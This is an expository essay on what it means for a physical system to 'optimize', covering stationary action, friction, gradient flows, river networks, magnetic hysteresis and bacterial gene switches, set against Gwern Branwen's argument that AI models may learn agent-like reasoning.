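# Do dissipative, path-dependent and circulating systems show that agents need not be optimizers?

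## What does it mean to say that a system optimizes something?

Scientists in many fields predict what a system will do by identifying a quantity that its behavior minimizes or maximizes. A ray of light passing from air into water takes the quickest route between two points. A ball in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point. Economists model a trader as someone who picks whatever yields the most utility, a number that represents how much the trader values an outcome. People say that all three "optimize" something. They say the same of artificial intelligence (AI), and one of the main worries about AI is that capable systems will optimize for the wrong thing. Some of these descriptions are hard to apply to systems with friction, memory or circulating motion. Whether that tells us anything about AI depends on which description is hard to apply.

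Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues unusually directly from physics to agency. He must have added the appendix containing this argument later, because it discusses SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model plans a robot's actions.

Branwen observes that models trained on human writing learn to imitate agents, because the writing is full of people who make plans and carry them out. He thinks a model trained only on, say, the hydrology of rivers might also learn to think like an agent. People already predict natural systems by treating them as agents, a habit that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Someone with a map can predict a river's course by supposing that it "wants" to lose height, without simulating its currents or believing that it really has desires. Branwen holds that this way of reasoning is mathematically equivalent to the step-by-step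 calculation and usually much easier, and that it works equally well for the orbit of a planet, the path of light through water and the course of evolution. In each case, one specifies the system and a quantity, then looks for the sequence of actions that makes the quantity smallest or largest. Training pushes a neural network toward methods that save computation across many problems, so a large enough network might learn this one method instead of a separate one for each system. It would then be thinking like an agent.

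He acknowledges that the recipe can take more work than solving a problem directly, and that a network modeling only Pluto's orbit would not need to learn it, because the system and the quantity would never change. A network would need enough capacity, varied data and long training before the general method became worthwhile. He calls the amount of variety needed "an empirical matter", and says that nobody could tell in advance whether a few thousand distant solar systems would be enough. He concludes, under the label "Ambient Agency", that developers cannot count on removing agency from a model by filtering its training data. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles*, a reply from October 2025, denies that the recipe applies anywhere near universally.

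Branwen's examples involve different kinds of minimizing. Water flowing downhill loses height at each step, whereas whether light takes the quickest route depends on the whole route and both its ends. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, says in *Defining optimization* that no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system exists, and counts finding one among its core problems. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception of alignment, "takeover avoidance", on which an AI system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Applying that test requires some view of what optimizing is.

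### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl can illustrate a few terms from the study of dynamical systems. Suppose first that thick honey fills the bowl, so the ball creeps without building up momentum and its position alone determines what it does next. The *state space* is the set of all conditions the system can be in, which here is the plane of positions (x, y) seen from above, with the bottom of the bowl at (0, 0). The *flow* gives the direction and speed of change at every point of that plane. If the height of the bowl is V = (x² + y²)/2, its slope at (x, y) points outward with components (x, y). The ball creeps the opposite way, so the flow is (−x, −y). Height here is a *potential*, which assigns a single number to each state and whose slope gives the flow. A flow that always runs straight down the slope of a potential is a *gradient flow*.

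"Straight down" depends on a way of measuring distance, which mathematicians call a *metric*. Steepness is height lost per unit of distance, so changing the metric can change which direction is steepest. If a step in the y direction counts as twice as long as before, the same bowl yields the flow (−x, −y/4). A ball released at (1, 1) then moves mostly in the x direction at first and curves toward the center instead of heading straight there, though it still loses height all the way. The same potential can therefore give many different flows under different metrics.

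Without the honey, a marble's next move depends on its velocity as well as its position, so the state space has to include both. The marble overshoots the bottom and climbs the far side, so its height can rise as well as fall. But its total energy, from height and motion combined, never rises, because friction drains it. A quantity that never rises as the system moves is a *Lyapunov function*. The potential of a gradient flow is always one, but not every Lyapunov function is such a potential. A Lyapunov function rules out moves that raise its value, but doesn't determine which of the many moves that lower it the system makes. With or without honey, the marble ends at rest at the bottom. That state is an *attractor*, a small set of states (here just one) that the system approaches from a wide range of starting points.

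### Four meanings

**Stationary action.** In mechanics, "optimizes" often describes a whole path. Physicists assign a number, the *action*, to every path that a system might take between two given points in a given time. According to a *variational principle*, the actual path makes the action stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to a first approximation. For a particle with no force on it, the action is its kinetic energy summed over time. If a particle of mass 1 moves at steady speed from position 0 to position 1 in one unit of time, its action is 0.5. If we add a wobble of size ε, so that the position at time t is t + ε sin(πt), the action becomes 0.5 + π²ε²/4. The action is stationary at steady speed because the extra term is proportional to ε² rather than ε, so a wobble ten times smaller changes the action a hundred times less. Requiring the action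 to be stationary for every possible wobble gives Newton's law that a free particle keeps its velocity.

Here the steady path also happens to have the least action. In general a stationary path need not, just as the ground is level at a mountain pass as well as at the bottom of a valley. The physicist also supplies the end point before using the principle to find the path, so the principle gives no reason to expect that the particle would return to that point after being disturbed.

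**Descent.** A system can also optimize by running down a potential, as the ball in honey does. This is a claim about each moment, with no end point given in advance, and it can be tested on closed loops. If a flow is the slope of a potential, then the amount by which it points along the path, added up around any closed loop, must be zero, just as hikers who walk a loop return to the altitude they started from, however hilly the route.

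Suppose the flow is (−x, −y) and the loop is the circle of radius 1. At the point (cos t, sin t), the direction of travel around the circle is (−sin t, cos t), and the flow is (−cos t, −sin t). Multiplying the matching components and adding the results gives cos t sin t − sin t cos t = 0. The flow points straight inward everywhere on the circle, so the total around the loop is 0. The height of the bowl is a potential for this flow, but the result for one loop would not prove that a potential exists, because the total must be 0 around every loop.

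At the point (cos t, sin t), the flow (−y, x) is (−sin t, cos t), which is also the direction of travel around the circle. Their dot product is sin² t + cos² t = 1 everywhere on the circle, so the total over one full circle is 2π. No potential can have this flow as its slope, because the total would then be zero. Changing the metric doesn't help either. A system with this flow returns to its starting point, but a potential that fell the whole way around would need to have a lower value there than it had at the start.

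A similar test applies to stationary action. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* gives the condition, which comes from a 1972 textbook by Finlayson. A set of equations comes from a variational principle only if the same kind of sum, taken along a route through the space of possible motions, depends only on the route's two ends. The idea is the same as before, except that whole motions replace points in the plane.

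**Robust convergence.** Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. This definition mentions neither actions nor potentials. He applies it to whole physical systems, without first dividing them into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

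One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of 2 by stepping repeatedly down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone replaces the current estimate with another positive number during the run, the program still reaches the same answer, as long as its steps are small enough. Most software would crash or print something wrong after a change like that. Another example is a crew of builders sealed in with their materials and a blueprint. If someone removes some walls overnight, the builders will put up new ones. A tree also counts, because it can sprout again after someone cuts it off at the base, though no separate part of it does the optimizing.

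Flint's non-examples are at least as useful. Nudging one billiard ball while the others are moving changes where they all come to rest. The balls lose kinetic energy throughout, so the table has a Lyapunov function but still isn't an optimizing system. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only water that starts inside ends up there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. The universe as a whole, as it drifts toward maximum disorder, is an extremely weak case at best, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to that target.

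Optimizing in this sense comes in degrees. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley by itself, but a barrier will stop it. If a robot has the task of getting the ball there, the two together are more robust, because they can cope with barriers too. Flint also considers how easily the target could be changed, which he calls retargetability. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells might make it take the ball to the top of the hill instead, whereas no microscopic change will make gravity move the ball there. Retargetability is probably better than robustness alone at separating the cases that worry AI researchers from those that don't.

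The definition is broad enough to include a metal bar whose temperature evens out. Almost any system also satisfies it if the person describing the system adds variables to the state space that the dynamics reset to zero at every step, because this makes the basin enormous while the target stays the same size. *Defining optimization* accepts cases like the metal bar, treating attractors as real but boring optimizers and agents as the interesting case. Agents seem to add the ability to reach a target in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one they will meet.

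**Fit to a utility function.** Finally, one can say that a system optimizes if some utility function ranks its choices highest. Without restrictions on the utility function, this definition is empty, because any sequence of choices fits a function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. The pseudonymous writer Janus made a similar objection to Branwen's description of GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus compared it to describing physics as an agent that cares only about evolving the universe according to the laws of physics. Branwen embraced the comparison and replied that such a framing is natural, powerful and simpler than the alternative.

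His reply suggests that the claim has content only if the function is simple and stays fixed while circumstances change, so that it predicts choices nobody has yet seen. Here, a system is "goal-directed" if a fixed and fairly simple objective predicts its behavior well, including in new circumstances. A utility function also puts outcomes in order, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Researchers can rank the states of a physical system in this way too, but *Order-theoretic optimization* warns against inferring from the ranking that the system contains anyone for whom some states are better.

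*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a rule with three inputs: a starting probability for each state of the world, a function that assigns each state a value, and a number for optimizing power. At zero power the probabilities stay the same. As power grows without limit, they concentrate on the states with the highest values. Suppose three equally likely states have values 0, 1 and 2, and the rule multiplies each probability by e^(power × value) and rescales. The best state then has a probability of about 67 percent at power 1 and more than 99 percent at power 5. This partly resembles Flint's convergence, but here one specifies the value function first and can swap it for another, and the definition doesn't include a path or a potential.

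### One motion, different verdicts

The circulating flow (−y, x) counts as optimizing under some of these meanings but not others. With x as position and y as velocity with its sign reversed, it describes a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. It has no potential, as the loop test showed. It also fails Flint's definition, because a push moves the weight to a larger or smaller cycle and nothing brings it back. Yet it is a textbook case of stationary action, where the action is the energy of motion minus the energy stored in the spring, summed over time. A utility function also fits it, but only in the empty sense that some utility function fits any system.

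So a counterexample to one meaning of "optimize" may not be a counterexample to the others, and its effect on Branwen's recipe depends on which meaning it applies to. If a system has no stationary action, nobody can predict it the way he predicts light and planets, but someone with a map might still be able to say where the river ends.

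## Does friction break the description?

Nearly everything that moves on Earth loses usable energy to its surroundings through friction, drag, electrical resistance or the repeated magnetizing of iron. Physicists call this loss *dissipation*, and it is the usual reason for saying that a system has no stationary action. Richard Feynman wrote that the principle of stationary action works only for conservative systems, whose forces all come from a potential, as Allison, Pearce and Abbott (2014) report in *A Variational Approach to the Analysis of Dissipative Electromechanical Systems*. He was right about the principle in its usual form, but there are several other ways to write an action for a system with friction, so it matters what has to be given up to use them. It also matters how friction affects the other meanings of "optimize".

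### Stationary, not least

The popular name, "the principle of least action", is misleading even without friction. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the action is mx′²/2 − kx²/2 summed over time, where x is the weight's distance from its rest point and x′ is its velocity. Moriconi (2021) proves in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* that the weight's actual path is sure to have the least action only if it lasts less than half a cycle, which is a time of π√(m/k).

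The proof compares the actual path with one that deviates from it between the same endpoints. Because the actual path obeys Newton's law, the terms that mix path and deviation cancel. The action of the altered path is therefore the action of the actual path plus that of the deviation taken alone. The actual path has the least action if no deviation has negative action. A deviation shaped like a single hump of height κ, lasting the whole time τ, has the action (mκ²τ/4)(π²/τ² − ω²), which is positive if τ is shorter than half a cycle and negative if τ is longer.

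Suppose m and k are both 1 and the path lasts three quarters of a cycle. A deviation with a single hump of height κ lowers the action by about 0.65κ². A deviation that rises to κ in the first half and dips to −κ in the second half raises the action by about 0.92κ². The actual path is therefore a *saddle point* of the action, neither a minimum nor a maximum.

Moriconi compares this with routes on a globe. The shortest route from the north pole to a nearby point runs along a meridian. Someone who continues past the south pole is still going straight, but a shorter route now exists on the other side. All the meridians meet at the south pole, just as all swings that leave the rest point together return to it together after half a cycle, however wide they are. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) calls such meeting points kinetic foci and gives the general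 rule that, in conservative systems, the action is a minimum before the first focus and a saddle after it.

Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis proposed a principle of least action in 1744 and thought it had a theological meaning. In 1746 he called it "a principle so wise and so worthy of the Supreme Being", as Helrich recounts in *Is There a Basis for Teleology in Physics?* (2007). Voltaire ridiculed him in a widely read lampoon. Meanwhile Leonhard Euler, and later Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton, made the vague idea mathematically exact.

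*Between Laws and Models*, a philosophical study of this branch of mechanics, argues that the principle doesn't involve purpose, though it seems to because it takes the end point as given. The argument is mathematical and doesn't rely on a general objection to purposes in nature. The principle is equivalent to an equation that determines what happens next from the present position and velocity, so explaining the motion by earlier causes works at least as well. According to *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015), physicists now generally accept the principle only as a mathematical tool. The saddles are a further problem for Maupertuis, because the path of a weight that bounces for longer than half a cycle doesn't minimize the action.

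### The damped spring

Simple friction adds a force that is proportional to the velocity and opposes it. The equation for the weight becomes mx″ + cx′ + kx = 0, where x″ is the acceleration and c is the strength of the friction. In 1887 Hermann von Helmholtz published a condition for an equation like this to come from an action.

Helmholtz's condition resembles the loop test for potentials. In an equivalent form of that test, a flow is the slope of a potential only if a small shift in y changes the x component of the flow by as much as an equal shift in x changes the y component. Helmholtz's condition compares moments in time instead of directions. A nudge to the path at time s must change the left side of the equation at time t by as much as an equal nudge at time t changes it at time s.

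Dividing time into short steps of length h shows how friction violates this. The acceleration is roughly (next position − 2 × present position + previous position)/h², and the velocity is roughly (next position − previous position)/2h. In the equation at time t, the position at t + h has coefficient m/h² + c/2h, while in the equation at t + h, the position at t has coefficient m/h² − c/2h. These coefficients are equal only if c = 0.

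Nigam and Banerjee (2016), in *A Brief Review of Helmholtz Conditions*, do the same calculation with calculus. For a single equation, Helmholtz's condition requires the derivative of the left side with respect to velocity to equal the rate of change of its derivative with respect to acceleration. Here the first is c and the second is zero because m doesn't change, so the condition fails. Bauer proved more generally in 1931 that no linear system with dissipation and constant coefficients has equations of motion that come from a variational principle.

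### Repairing the action

Bauer's result applies only to the equation as written. Multiplying an equation by something that is never zero doesn't change its solutions, but can make it pass Helmholtz's test. For the damped spring, multiplying by e^(ct/m) works. In the version with short steps, this makes the later equation's factor slightly larger than the earlier one's, which cancels the mismatch. The resulting action is the sum over time of e^(ct/m)(mx′²/2 − kx²/2). Physicists have known this action since the 1940s, according to *Inverse variational problem for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2020).

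This action depends on time as well as the motion. If m and c are both 1, a swing ten seconds after the start counts about 22,000 times as much as the same swing at the start. Writing the action down also requires knowing the ratio of friction to mass.

Harry Bateman avoided the dependence on time in 1931 by inventing a second oscillator, with position y and negative friction, that obeys my″ − cy′ + ky = 0. Both oscillators' equations follow from a single action, the integral over time of mx′y′ + (c/2)(xy′ − x′y) − kxy. Neither equation contains the other's variable, so if the second oscillator starts at rest at y = 0, it stays there and gains none of the energy that the first one loses. The quantity mx′y′ + kxy stays constant, and it combines the variables of both oscillators.

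The same idea works for any set of equations, as Gitman and Kupriyanov (2007) point out in *On the action principle for a system of differential equations*. One multiplies each equation by a new variable, adds the results and calls the sum over time an action. They note that someone then has to interpret the new variables. Because the method works for every system, we learn nothing specific about one system from the fact that it works there, much as we learn nothing from a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happened.

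Galley (2012), in *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems*, begins by noting that the usual action principle fixes the beginning and end of a path, whereas people predict a damped system's motion from its initial position and velocity. He considers two coupled oscillators. If one solves for the first and puts the solution back into the usual action, the resulting equation for the second depends on that oscillator's future as well as its past, and contains no dissipation.

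Galley replaces each path with two histories, x₁ and x₂. They start from the same given state and must agree at the end, but their shared endpoint is not fixed. The new action is the usual action of x₁ minus the usual action of x₂, plus an extra term, K, that couples the two. Galley finds where this action is stationary, then sets the histories equal. For simple drag, K is −c times the difference between the histories times their average velocity, and the method gives the correct equation with friction. It can also handle drag that grows with the square of the speed.

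*Introducing SINFONIA* (2026), which uses Galley's method to compute orbits, describes the two histories as auxiliary variables rather than separate physical systems. These histories are closely related to Bateman's pair, whose action has the form Galley requires, as *Quantization of nonlinear non-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) notes. In Galley's version, the invented oscillator becomes the difference between the two histories, which is set to zero at the end of the calculation.

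The physicist has to choose K to give the right friction, unless they model whatever causes it. Galley does model the cause in one case, by coupling an oscillator to a very large number of others and deriving the familiar loss of energy. This supports an older remark by the physicist Cornelius Lanczos, whom Allison and colleagues also quote, that frictional forces would probably not appear in a description that included the molecules. It is also hard to think of the system as optimizing Galley's action. Once the histories are equal, the action for simple drag is zero for every path, including those the system never takes, so its value doesn't rank the actual path above any other.

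Allison and colleagues prefer Riewe's method, which uses derivatives of order one half. Applying such a derivative twice to position gives velocity, so the action can include a term that yields a friction force. The value of a half-order derivative at one moment depends on a whole stretch of the path. They concede that the calculations are complicated enough to make mistakes likely.

### One equation or two

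Like the damped spring's equation, any single equation for an acceleration can be multiplied by a factor that lets it be derived from an action. Sonin proved this in 1886 and Gaston Darboux showed it in 1894, according to *Isotropic submanifolds and the inverse problem for mechanical constrained systems* (2014). There are infinitely many such factors, and they give actions that differ in more than trivial ways. So even if a damped system makes some quantity stationary, it would be wrong to call it *the* quantity that the system optimizes.

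With two equations, the repair can fail. Jesse Douglas gave an example in 1941: x″ + y′ = 0 and y″ + y = 0. Here y swings like a weight on a frictionless spring, and its velocity drives x, but x has no effect on y. The repair can use four factors, two that multiply the equations separately and two that mix them. Gitman and Kupriyanov prove that no choice of factors works, because the conditions for an action require the mixing factors to be zero. These conditions then require the factor on the x equation to be zero too, which would erase that equation.

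Douglas's example has no variational principle because the influence in it runs only one way. It loses no energy to friction, and reversing time and flipping the sign of y leaves its two equations unchanged. Helrich writes that a variational principle requires laws that are reversible in time. Douglas's example shows that reversibility is not sufficient, and it is not necessary either if one allows a factor like e^(ct/m).

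Even this pair has an action if one treats the velocities as separate variables and writes four first-order differential equations. Gitman and Kupriyanov show that any system has an action in this form. However, their general construction uses the system's solution, the rule that gives its state at every later time from its state at the start, so anyone who can construct the action this way can already predict the system.

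This matters for Branwen's argument because he recommends the variational method as a shortcut. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* objects that converting a system into a variational problem usually requires already understanding its dynamics. The objection has limited force for the damped spring, since one number is enough to write the factor, but it is decisive for Douglas's pair. Mathematicians have fully solved the general problem only for at most two equations, and *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (2026) attempts to extend the theory to systems with constraints and dissipation.

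### The river

Branwen's river is harder still. The Navier-Stokes equations describe the motion of viscous fluids such as water, and *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* says that they cannot come from a variational principle. This is true if the action may contain only the fluid's own velocity and pressure, but not in general, because Bateman's trick applies to these equations as it does to all others. The difficulty in a steady flow is that moving water carries its momentum with it, so conditions upstream affect those downstream more than the reverse. This is similar to the one-way influence in Douglas's pair.

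In a very slow, sticky flow, such as honey creeping through a pipe, this effect is negligible and a variational principle does exist. Helmholtz showed in 1868 that such a flow, if steady, dissipates less energy than any other flow of the same incompressible fluid with the same velocities at the boundary. The principle applies when the Reynolds number, which compares momentum with viscosity, is well below 1. This number is speed times depth divided by kinematic viscosity, and it is about a million for a river one meter deep flowing at one meter per second.

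Still, Branwen's reader with a map doesn't need a variational principle for the water's velocity, only the knowledge that water runs downhill. This rule of descent works well until the water reaches a hollow. If the river really chose whichever course brought it lowest, it would climb out whenever there was lower ground beyond the rim. Instead the water stops and forms a pond. The rivers that feed the Great Salt Lake in Utah end there, about 1,280 meters above the sea. The reader can improve the rule by assuming that water fills each hollow and then spills over the lowest point of the rim, with some allowance for evaporation. But that means roughly following the water step by step, which is the work that treating the river as an agent was meant to save.

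The shape of a whole river network, which erosion alters over thousands of years, is a better case for optimization. The hydrologist Andrea Rinaldo and colleagues studied a model in which the energy lost in a channel is proportional to its length times the square root of its flow. Two channels that each carry one unit of water lose 2 units of energy per kilometer, whereas a single channel that carries both units loses only 1.41. Merging therefore saves energy, but it can make the water travel farther.

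Rinaldo and colleagues found that networks at a local minimum of total energy loss have branching statistics very similar to those of real rivers. At a local minimum, no small rerouting would reduce the loss, though a complete rearrangement might. The networks with the lowest loss of all have noticeably different statistics. So we would predict river networks better by assuming that the landscape reduces the loss in small steps until no small step reduces it further than by assuming that it reaches the lowest possible loss.

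### What friction makes possible

The usual form of stationary action does not cover friction, but a system without friction cannot converge on anything. Suppose we plot the position and velocity of the weight on a spring, and mark a patch of starting states. Without friction, the patch turns and may change shape over time, but its area stays the same. Liouville's theorem extends this to all frictionless motion that comes from an action in the usual way, with volume in place of area when there are more coordinates.

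The frictionless weight fails Flint's definition of an optimizing system because there can be no attractor if volume never shrinks. With friction, the area of the patch shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct/m). If m and c are both 1, it falls to about 1/22,000 of its original size in ten seconds.

That is the same number as before because the repair offsets this shrinking. In the action repaired with e^(ct/m), the quantity that acts as momentum is mx′ times e^(ct/m). If we draw the patch using position and this stretched momentum, the scale stretches as fast as the motion shrinks the patch, so the area stays constant and the system looks frictionless. The weight still comes to rest, but we can no longer see its convergence in the area.

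*Chaos and Coexisting Attractors of Kolmogorov-Type Permanent-Magnet Synchronous Generators* gives an engineering example. Without damping or outside torques, a generator's equations conserve volume and its motion repeats periodically. When only the damping is restored, a measure of the generator's energy falls continually and the system becomes stable.

Liouville's theorem applies to a complete system, so one part can settle down while the rest spreads out. In Galley's example, an oscillator coupled to a great many others comes to rest while the whole collection conserves energy and phase-space volume. Anything that converges on a target in a world whose fundamental laws preserve this volume must likewise spread out its surroundings, so Flint's builders have to release heat into theirs as they work.

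When friction is strong, a system's motion becomes a gradient flow. Suppose m and k are both 1 and c is 10. The damped spring's motion is then a sum of two parts, one decaying at about 9.9 per second and the other at about 0.10 per second. Within a second the faster part has almost vanished, and the spring creeps toward its rest point with a velocity close to −kx/c, which is the slope of its stored energy divided by the friction and taken downhill. This is why the position of the ball in honey was enough to determine what it did next. With weaker friction, the flow through positions and velocities combines a circulating part with a descending one, and one can write both as a single matrix acting on the slope of the energy.

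Something similar is possible for fluids if the description includes the heat that friction produces. In *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria*, Bressan, Kraus and colleagues (2025) study systems whose motion combines a part that conserves energy with a part that moves up the slope of entropy, a measure of disorder. Various models of fluids have this structure. Bressan and colleagues show that such a system doesn't always reach the state with the highest entropy among all states with the same energy, because the part that raises entropy can vanish first.

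### Systems that never run down

A river doesn't come to rest, because sunlight keeps lifting water back to the hills. Many other systems take in usable energy as fast as they dissipate it, and so reach a steady state in which things keep moving. One proposal is that such a system minimizes its entropy production, the rate at which it creates disorder. Ilya Prigogine proved a theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It holds close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, and it requires the coefficients relating flows to forces to be constant and symmetric.

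Electrical resistors are a simple example. Suppose 3 amperes divide between a 1-ohm resistor and a 2-ohm resistor. The first carries 2 amperes and the second carries 1, and together they produce 6 watts of heat. An even split would produce 6.75 watts, and sending all the current through the 1-ohm resistor would produce 9. If both resistors are at the same temperature, the split that produces the least heat also produces the least entropy.

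This changes if the 1-ohm resistor stays at 300 kelvin and the 2-ohm resistor at 600. Entropy production is heat divided by temperature, so an even split of the current would now minimize it, but the current still divides two to one. Muschik, Van and Papenfuss (2000) explain in *Variational Principles in Thermodynamics* that the equations of thermodynamics generally don't meet the symmetry condition for a variational principle, so the principles people construct for them cannot be true variational principles.

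In 1975 the physicist Rolf Landauer used simple circuits to argue that minimum entropy production can fail even near equilibrium. When a 1-volt battery is connected to a 1-ohm resistor and a coil, the current starts at zero and climbs toward 1 ampere, because the coil gives it a kind of inertia. The heat from the resistor climbs from zero toward 1 watt, so the steady state has the highest entropy production of the whole process. If a capacitor replaces the coil, the current starts at 1 ampere and falls to zero, and the heat falls with it. Prigogine's result covers systems without inertia, like the ball in honey.

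Landauer also argued that no quantity measured only at the steady states can determine which of them a system will occupy most. Suppose heat jostles particles between two equally deep wells. At a uniform temperature, they divide evenly. If only the slope from the bottom of the left well to the top of the barrier is heated, particles there are jostled harder, so they cross to the right more often and accumulate in the right well. If the barrier is five times the typical thermal energy and the heater doubles the temperature along the slope, the particles are about 12 times as dense at the bottom of the right well as at the bottom of the left. Conditions at the two bottoms haven't changed, so predicting where the particles will gather requires knowing the conditions all along the path between them.

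## Does dependence on the past break it?

Landauer's jostled particles eventually settle into the same proportions whichever well they start in. By contrast, on any ordinary time scale, an iron bar's magnetization depends on its history. When the bar sits inside a coil of wire and the current is turned up, the coil's magnetic field magnetizes the iron. When the current returns to zero, the iron stays partly magnetized, and it takes a current in the opposite direction to undo this. At zero current, the bar's north pole may be at either end, or the bar may have no poles at all, depending on earlier currents. This dependence of a system's response on past as well as present input is called *hysteresis*.

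People use "path dependence" to mean at least three different things, and only one of them rules out a potential, so dependence on the past is not enough to show that a system has none. Hysteresis seems to conflict with the idea that a system minimizes some quantity because, if iron always settled into the best state for the present magnetic field, its state would not depend on earlier fields.

### Several resting states, hidden memory and route-dependent totals

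A landscape with two hollows has several resting states. A ball can come to rest in either hollow, and its starting point determines which.

Hidden memory arises when an observer records only part of a system's state. A photograph of a weight on a spring, taken as the weight passes its rest point, doesn't show whether it is moving up or down. The weight can therefore move differently after two identical photographs, and the observer might conclude that its past matters. Someone who also measures its velocity can predict the motion without knowing the past.

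Some totals depend on the route. Dragging a crate across a floor takes more work along a detour, because friction resists every meter. The total along a path through the circulating flow (−y, x) also depends on the route, which is why the flow failed the loop test for a potential. From (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the total is π along the upper half of the unit circle and −π along the lower half.

A bumpy landscape normally has several resting states, so finding more than one is not evidence against a potential. Hidden memory shows only that the description leaves out a variable, and adding that variable doesn't settle whether a potential exists. For example, the position of a weight on a frictionless spring doesn't determine where it moves next, but its position and velocity together do. The flow through those two variables still circulates, so it has no potential. The same distinctions apply to a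 shopper whose choices depend on earlier purchases, or a neural network whose abilities depend on the order of its training examples.

### Downhill into the worse hollow

*Biased Double-well Potential*, on the physics blog Galileo Unbound, presents one of the simplest models of hysteresis. One version has the potential V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx, where x is the state and h is the input. For iron, x would be the magnetization and h the field. The flow runs down the slope of V, so x changes at the rate x − x³ + h. When h is 0, V has two equally deep hollows, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hump between them. A positive h makes the right hollow deeper than the left.

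Suppose h starts well below zero, where only the left hollow exists, and rises slowly enough for the system to stay at the bottom of that hollow. The right hollow becomes deeper than the left as h passes 0, but the system stays in the left one because the hump between them is in the way. At h = 0.2 the system rests at x = −0.879, where V is −0.06, while V at the bottom of the right hollow is −0.46.

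As h rises further, the left hollow gets shallower until its bottom meets the top of the hump. The slope, x³ − x − h, is zero at both the bottom and the top. Where they meet, the slope's rate of change, 3x² − 1, is also zero, which gives x = −0.577 and h = 0.385. Beyond that value of h, the left hollow is gone and the system runs down to the only remaining one, at x = 1.155. When h falls again, the system stays on the right until h reaches −0.385, then drops from x = 0.577 to x = −1.155.

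For every fixed h, V is a potential that the system never climbs. Yet the prediction that the system will be at the lowest V is wrong whenever h is between 0 and 0.385 on the way up, or between 0 and −0.385 on the way down. The rule that the system moves downhill from where it is works throughout. The same correction applies to Rinaldo's river networks.

The system also passes Flint's test for an optimizing system, but only within each hollow. At h = 0.2 the top of the hump is at x = −0.209. A push from −0.879 to −0.3 leaves the system to the left of the hump, and it returns to −0.879. A push to −0.1 takes it past the hump, and it settles permanently in the other hollow.

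The trips up and down trace a loop on a graph of x against h, and the area of the loop is the energy lost in one cycle. Raising h from −0.385 to 0.385 lifts the hollow where the system rests from V = −0.667 to V = 0.083, which takes 0.75 units of work. The jump to the right takes V back down to −0.667, and friction turns the 0.75 units into heat. The return trip loses the same amount, so a full cycle loses 1.5 units. The iron in a transformer goes around such a loop 50 or 60 times a second, so manufacturers choose alloys with narrow loops.

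If h rises only to 0.3 before falling again, the system never jumps, and a slow enough cycle loses almost no energy. The heat therefore depends on the route h takes, even though the system has a potential at every fixed h. A route-dependent quantity rules out a potential only if it is the flow itself, added up along a path with the input held fixed.

Any flow with a single variable has a potential. There is only one route between two points on a line, so we can always define a height by adding up the flow along it. Hysteresis in one variable can therefore never be a counterexample to descent, but finding a potential for such a system is also trivial. With two or more variables, a potential may not exist.

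### Iron as a collection of switches

In the double-well model, h and x together determine what happens next, but two bars of iron can be in the same field with the same magnetization and still respond differently when the field changes.

Ferenc Preisach proposed a model in 1935 that explains this. It treats the iron as a large number of switches, each at either +1 or −1. A switch goes to +1 when the field rises past its upper threshold and to −1 when the field falls past its lower one. Between the thresholds, it stays as it was. The magnetization is the sum of all the switches, weighted if necessary.

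Two switches are enough to show the effect. Suppose an easy switch flips to +1 when the field rises to 1 and to −1 when it falls to −1, and a stiff switch does the same at 2 and −2. If the field starts at −3, both switches are at −1. Raising it to 1.5 and returning it to 0 flips only the easy switch, so the magnetization is 1 − 1 = 0. If the field instead starts at 3, both switches are at +1. Lowering it to −1.5 and returning it to 0 again flips only the easy switch, so the magnetization is −1 + 1 = 0. Raising the field to 1.5 now leaves the magnetization at 0 in the first case but increases it to 2 in the second.

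Anyone who knows the position of each switch can predict both results without knowing the history, so adding the switches to the state removes the path dependence. It also restores descent, because each switch behaves like a double well with its own thresholds. If the switches don't affect one another, their potentials add up to a potential for the whole collection, and the iron descends that potential in a space with one dimension for every switch.

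This description needs a lot of variables. With ten possible threshold levels and one switch for each pair of levels, there are 45 switches and about 35 trillion combinations of positions. Sweeping the field up and down can produce only 512 of them, because a field that rises to a new high flips every switch whose upper threshold it passes, which erases the effects of earlier, smaller swings. But 512 is still many more conditions than someone can distinguish by measuring the magnetization in a given field. Researchers also can't observe the switches directly. They have to infer how many switches have each pair of thresholds by reversing the field at many points and measuring how the magnetization responds. The switches may not match particular regions of the metal, since real regions influence their neighbors.

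We can describe any system as memoryless by counting its entire history as part of its present state, but that description is uninformative. Adding variables to the state is informative when they are few or measurable. Biologists have come close to doing this in living cells.

### Sugar and bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk. It uses one protein, a permease, to bring lactose into the cell, and another to digest it. A third protein, the repressor, normally blocks the genes for both, which belong to a group called the *lac* operon. The cell converts some lactose into a molecule that disables the repressor, so it makes more permease, which brings in more lactose. Experimenters often replace lactose with TMG, a similar molecule that disables the repressor but that the cell cannot digest.

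Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner found in 1957 that some concentrations of TMG preserve whichever state the cells are already in. Gordon, Halliday and colleagues explain why in *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* (2009). Cells that have permease accumulate enough TMG to keep making permease, whereas cells without it cannot accumulate TMG and so never start.

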